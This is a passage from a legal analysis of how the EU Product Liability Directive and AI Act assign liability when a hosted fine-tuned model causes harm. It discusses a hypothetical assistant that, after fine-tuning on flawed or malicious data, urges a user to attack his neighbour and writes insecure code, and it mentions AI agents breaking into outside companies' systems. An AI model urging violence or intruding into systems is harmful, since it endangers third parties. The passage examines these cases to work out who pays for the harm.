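- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
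- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A fine-tuning job that makes a model urge violence clearly meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on the provider's risk assessment. If the assessment covered fine-tuning on flawed data, the change was foreseen and is not substantial. On an ordinary reading, a provider that anticipated the problem would find it harder to pass responsibility to its customer than one that ignored it. This would give providers a poor incentive if liability depended entirely on this definition.

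Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to also become a new manufacturer under the directive. This would be workable with their combined test but not with the one-third threshold alone, because hardly any fine-tuning job would then count as substantial, even if a customer downloaded a model and deliberately made it dangerous.

For a hosted model, the definition of control should matter more. A modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer performs, authorises or consents to it. A manufacturer also has control while it can supply software updates. A provider that fine-tunes its own model meets all these conditions, since it runs the training, accepts the customer's file and can replace the model at any time. The customer would therefore not become the model's manufacturer, however much its data changed the model.

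The provider's best reply relies on a recital under which a company does not consent to an integration just by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. That would protect a company whose software merely accepts plug-ins, but it is much less useful to one that carries out the modification itself and charges for it. If the malicious firm's data broke the provider's rules, the provider did not consent to that particular change, but it still performed the training and could still update the model.

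The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service has most of the control that the definition describes. An industry representative at the US Chamber of Commerce told Bertuzzi that this concept of control ignores how software works, because software's features depend on how people use it. The complaint is fair for a developer that sells a program and occasionally fixes a bug, but less so for a hosted service.

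Liability is harder to predict when one company develops the model and another hosts it. If OpenAI allows Microsoft to fine-tune its models, it has probably authorised the modification, so it may remain liable for fine-tuning it never saw. For published weights, a licence that permits modification could arguably count as authorisation too. That literal reading would make a developer responsible for what strangers do to its model, and a court might well reject it. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

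### Two manufacturers and four defences

The firm can be liable even though it is not the model's manufacturer, because it makes the assistant and the fine-tuned model is a component of the assistant. The maker of a defective product is liable even when the defect is in a component it bought from someone else. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's maker controlled or authorised its integration. The neighbour could therefore claim the whole loss from either the firm or the provider.

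Four of the directive's defences could matter:

| Defence | Who would use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The defect arose after the product reached the market | Provider | Fails if a modification within the provider's control made the model defective |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time | Firm or provider | Weak, because researchers have published the effect and ways to detect it |
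| The product's design, or its maker's instructions, caused the defect | Provider, as component maker | The provider's best argument |
| The defect is in a part the modification did not affect | Anyone liable as the modifier | Seldom works, because fine-tuning can change behaviour on any subject |

The rule in the first row is almost the opposite of New York's rule in *Robinson*. Under the directive, a provider whose own later modification made the model dangerous can't avoid liability by proving that the base model was safe on release.

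Courts judge the second defence by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company knew. A small software firm could not defend itself by saying it had never read research on emergent misalignment. A provider would have to prove that nobody could have found the defect, not just that its own tests missed it. Countries that already deny this defence may keep doing so if they notify the Commission by 9 December.

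The third defence depends on whether training examples count as instructions. The provider would say that the firm's file specified how the model should behave and that the provider followed it. The neighbour would answer that the firm asked for a model that writes code, and that the provider chose the learning rate. He could also argue that the hosted model is a product in its own right, in which case the defence for component makers may not apply.

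If the provider is American, the neighbour can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act already requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who might be convenient to sue.

### What the neighbour would have to prove

The neighbour must prove a defect, his injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The European Parliament and Council state in a recital that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A detailed notice about flawed training data would therefore help the provider less here than against an American failure-to-warn claim, where it could be a good defence.

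The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and it sets no cap on damages. National law decides whether the neighbour also gets money for pain and suffering. The directive does not cover pure financial loss or damage to data that a business uses. The firm's flawed training code is most likely to lead to a hacked company database, and that harm would largely fall outside the directive.

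Once the neighbour has made a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This may include new documents they must compile from existing records. But if Microsoft kept only the verdict of its safety test, the order would not recover the answers.

A court presumes a defect in any of these situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

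- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An assistant that responds to a user's complaint about a neighbour by urging the user to attack him is arguably the software equivalent. Bertuzzi suggests that the second presumption of defectiveness might apply to a model if its developer breaches the AI Act by not telling its business customers about a relevant limitation. The neighbour would still have to show that this duty to inform was meant to protect people like him from violence.

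A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, told Bertuzzi that this rule was a "loose cannon" because judges in different countries could use it in unexpected ways.

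The presumption would help the neighbour show that faulty training data made the assistant dangerous. It would help him less in showing that the man would not have attacked him without the assistant's advice, because that is not really a technical question. The European Law Institute says causation is a particular hurdle when software only prompts a person to make a harmful decision, and leaves the problem to national law. But if the neighbour proves that the advice contributed to the attack, the attacker's guilt does not reduce what the companies owe the neighbour.

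### The three versions of the firm in Europe

Suppose the firm trains a model on Microsoft's service and launches the assistant in 2027 in a country that has put the directive into law. The neighbour can prove that the advice led to the attack.

The unaware firm is much worse off than under American negligence law, because it is the manufacturer of a defective assistant and having done nothing wrong is no defence. The provider is probably liable as well. If the neighbour collects full compensation from the firm, the firm can seek a share from the provider under national law.

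In the careless version, the neighbour's claim under the directive stays the same, because it does not depend on fault. The firm's failure to scan its code matters later, when the companies divide the loss. The provider's argument about instructions is most convincing in the malicious version, because the firm designed its file to produce a harmful model. But if a court rejects that argument, the firm's bad intentions will not reduce what the provider owes the neighbour, and the provider will have to try to recover the money from the firm.

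Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the neighbour. They can still agree between themselves who bears the loss, so the customer indemnities in American providers' contracts may remain valid in Europe. The directive expressly allows a small software supplier to have its business customer waive any claim for reimbursement. Bertuzzi warns that large AI companies may ask their customers for similar waivers, which would leave a small firm paying for a defect that a much larger company helped create.

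### The withdrawn directive on negligence

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so each EU country still applies its own negligence rules.

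After AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, some members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. At a debate on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

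Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, since fines under the AI Act do not go to victims. A more persuasive reply would be that the Product Liability Directive already covers physical injuries like the neighbour's. The gap in protection is larger for businesses. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of Parliament think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments go wrong.

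For hosted fine-tuning, a revived directive would matter most to a company whose database was hacked through the assistant's insecure code. That company cannot use the product liability rules, so it would have to prove that the software firm or the provider was careless, and they would hold most of the evidence.
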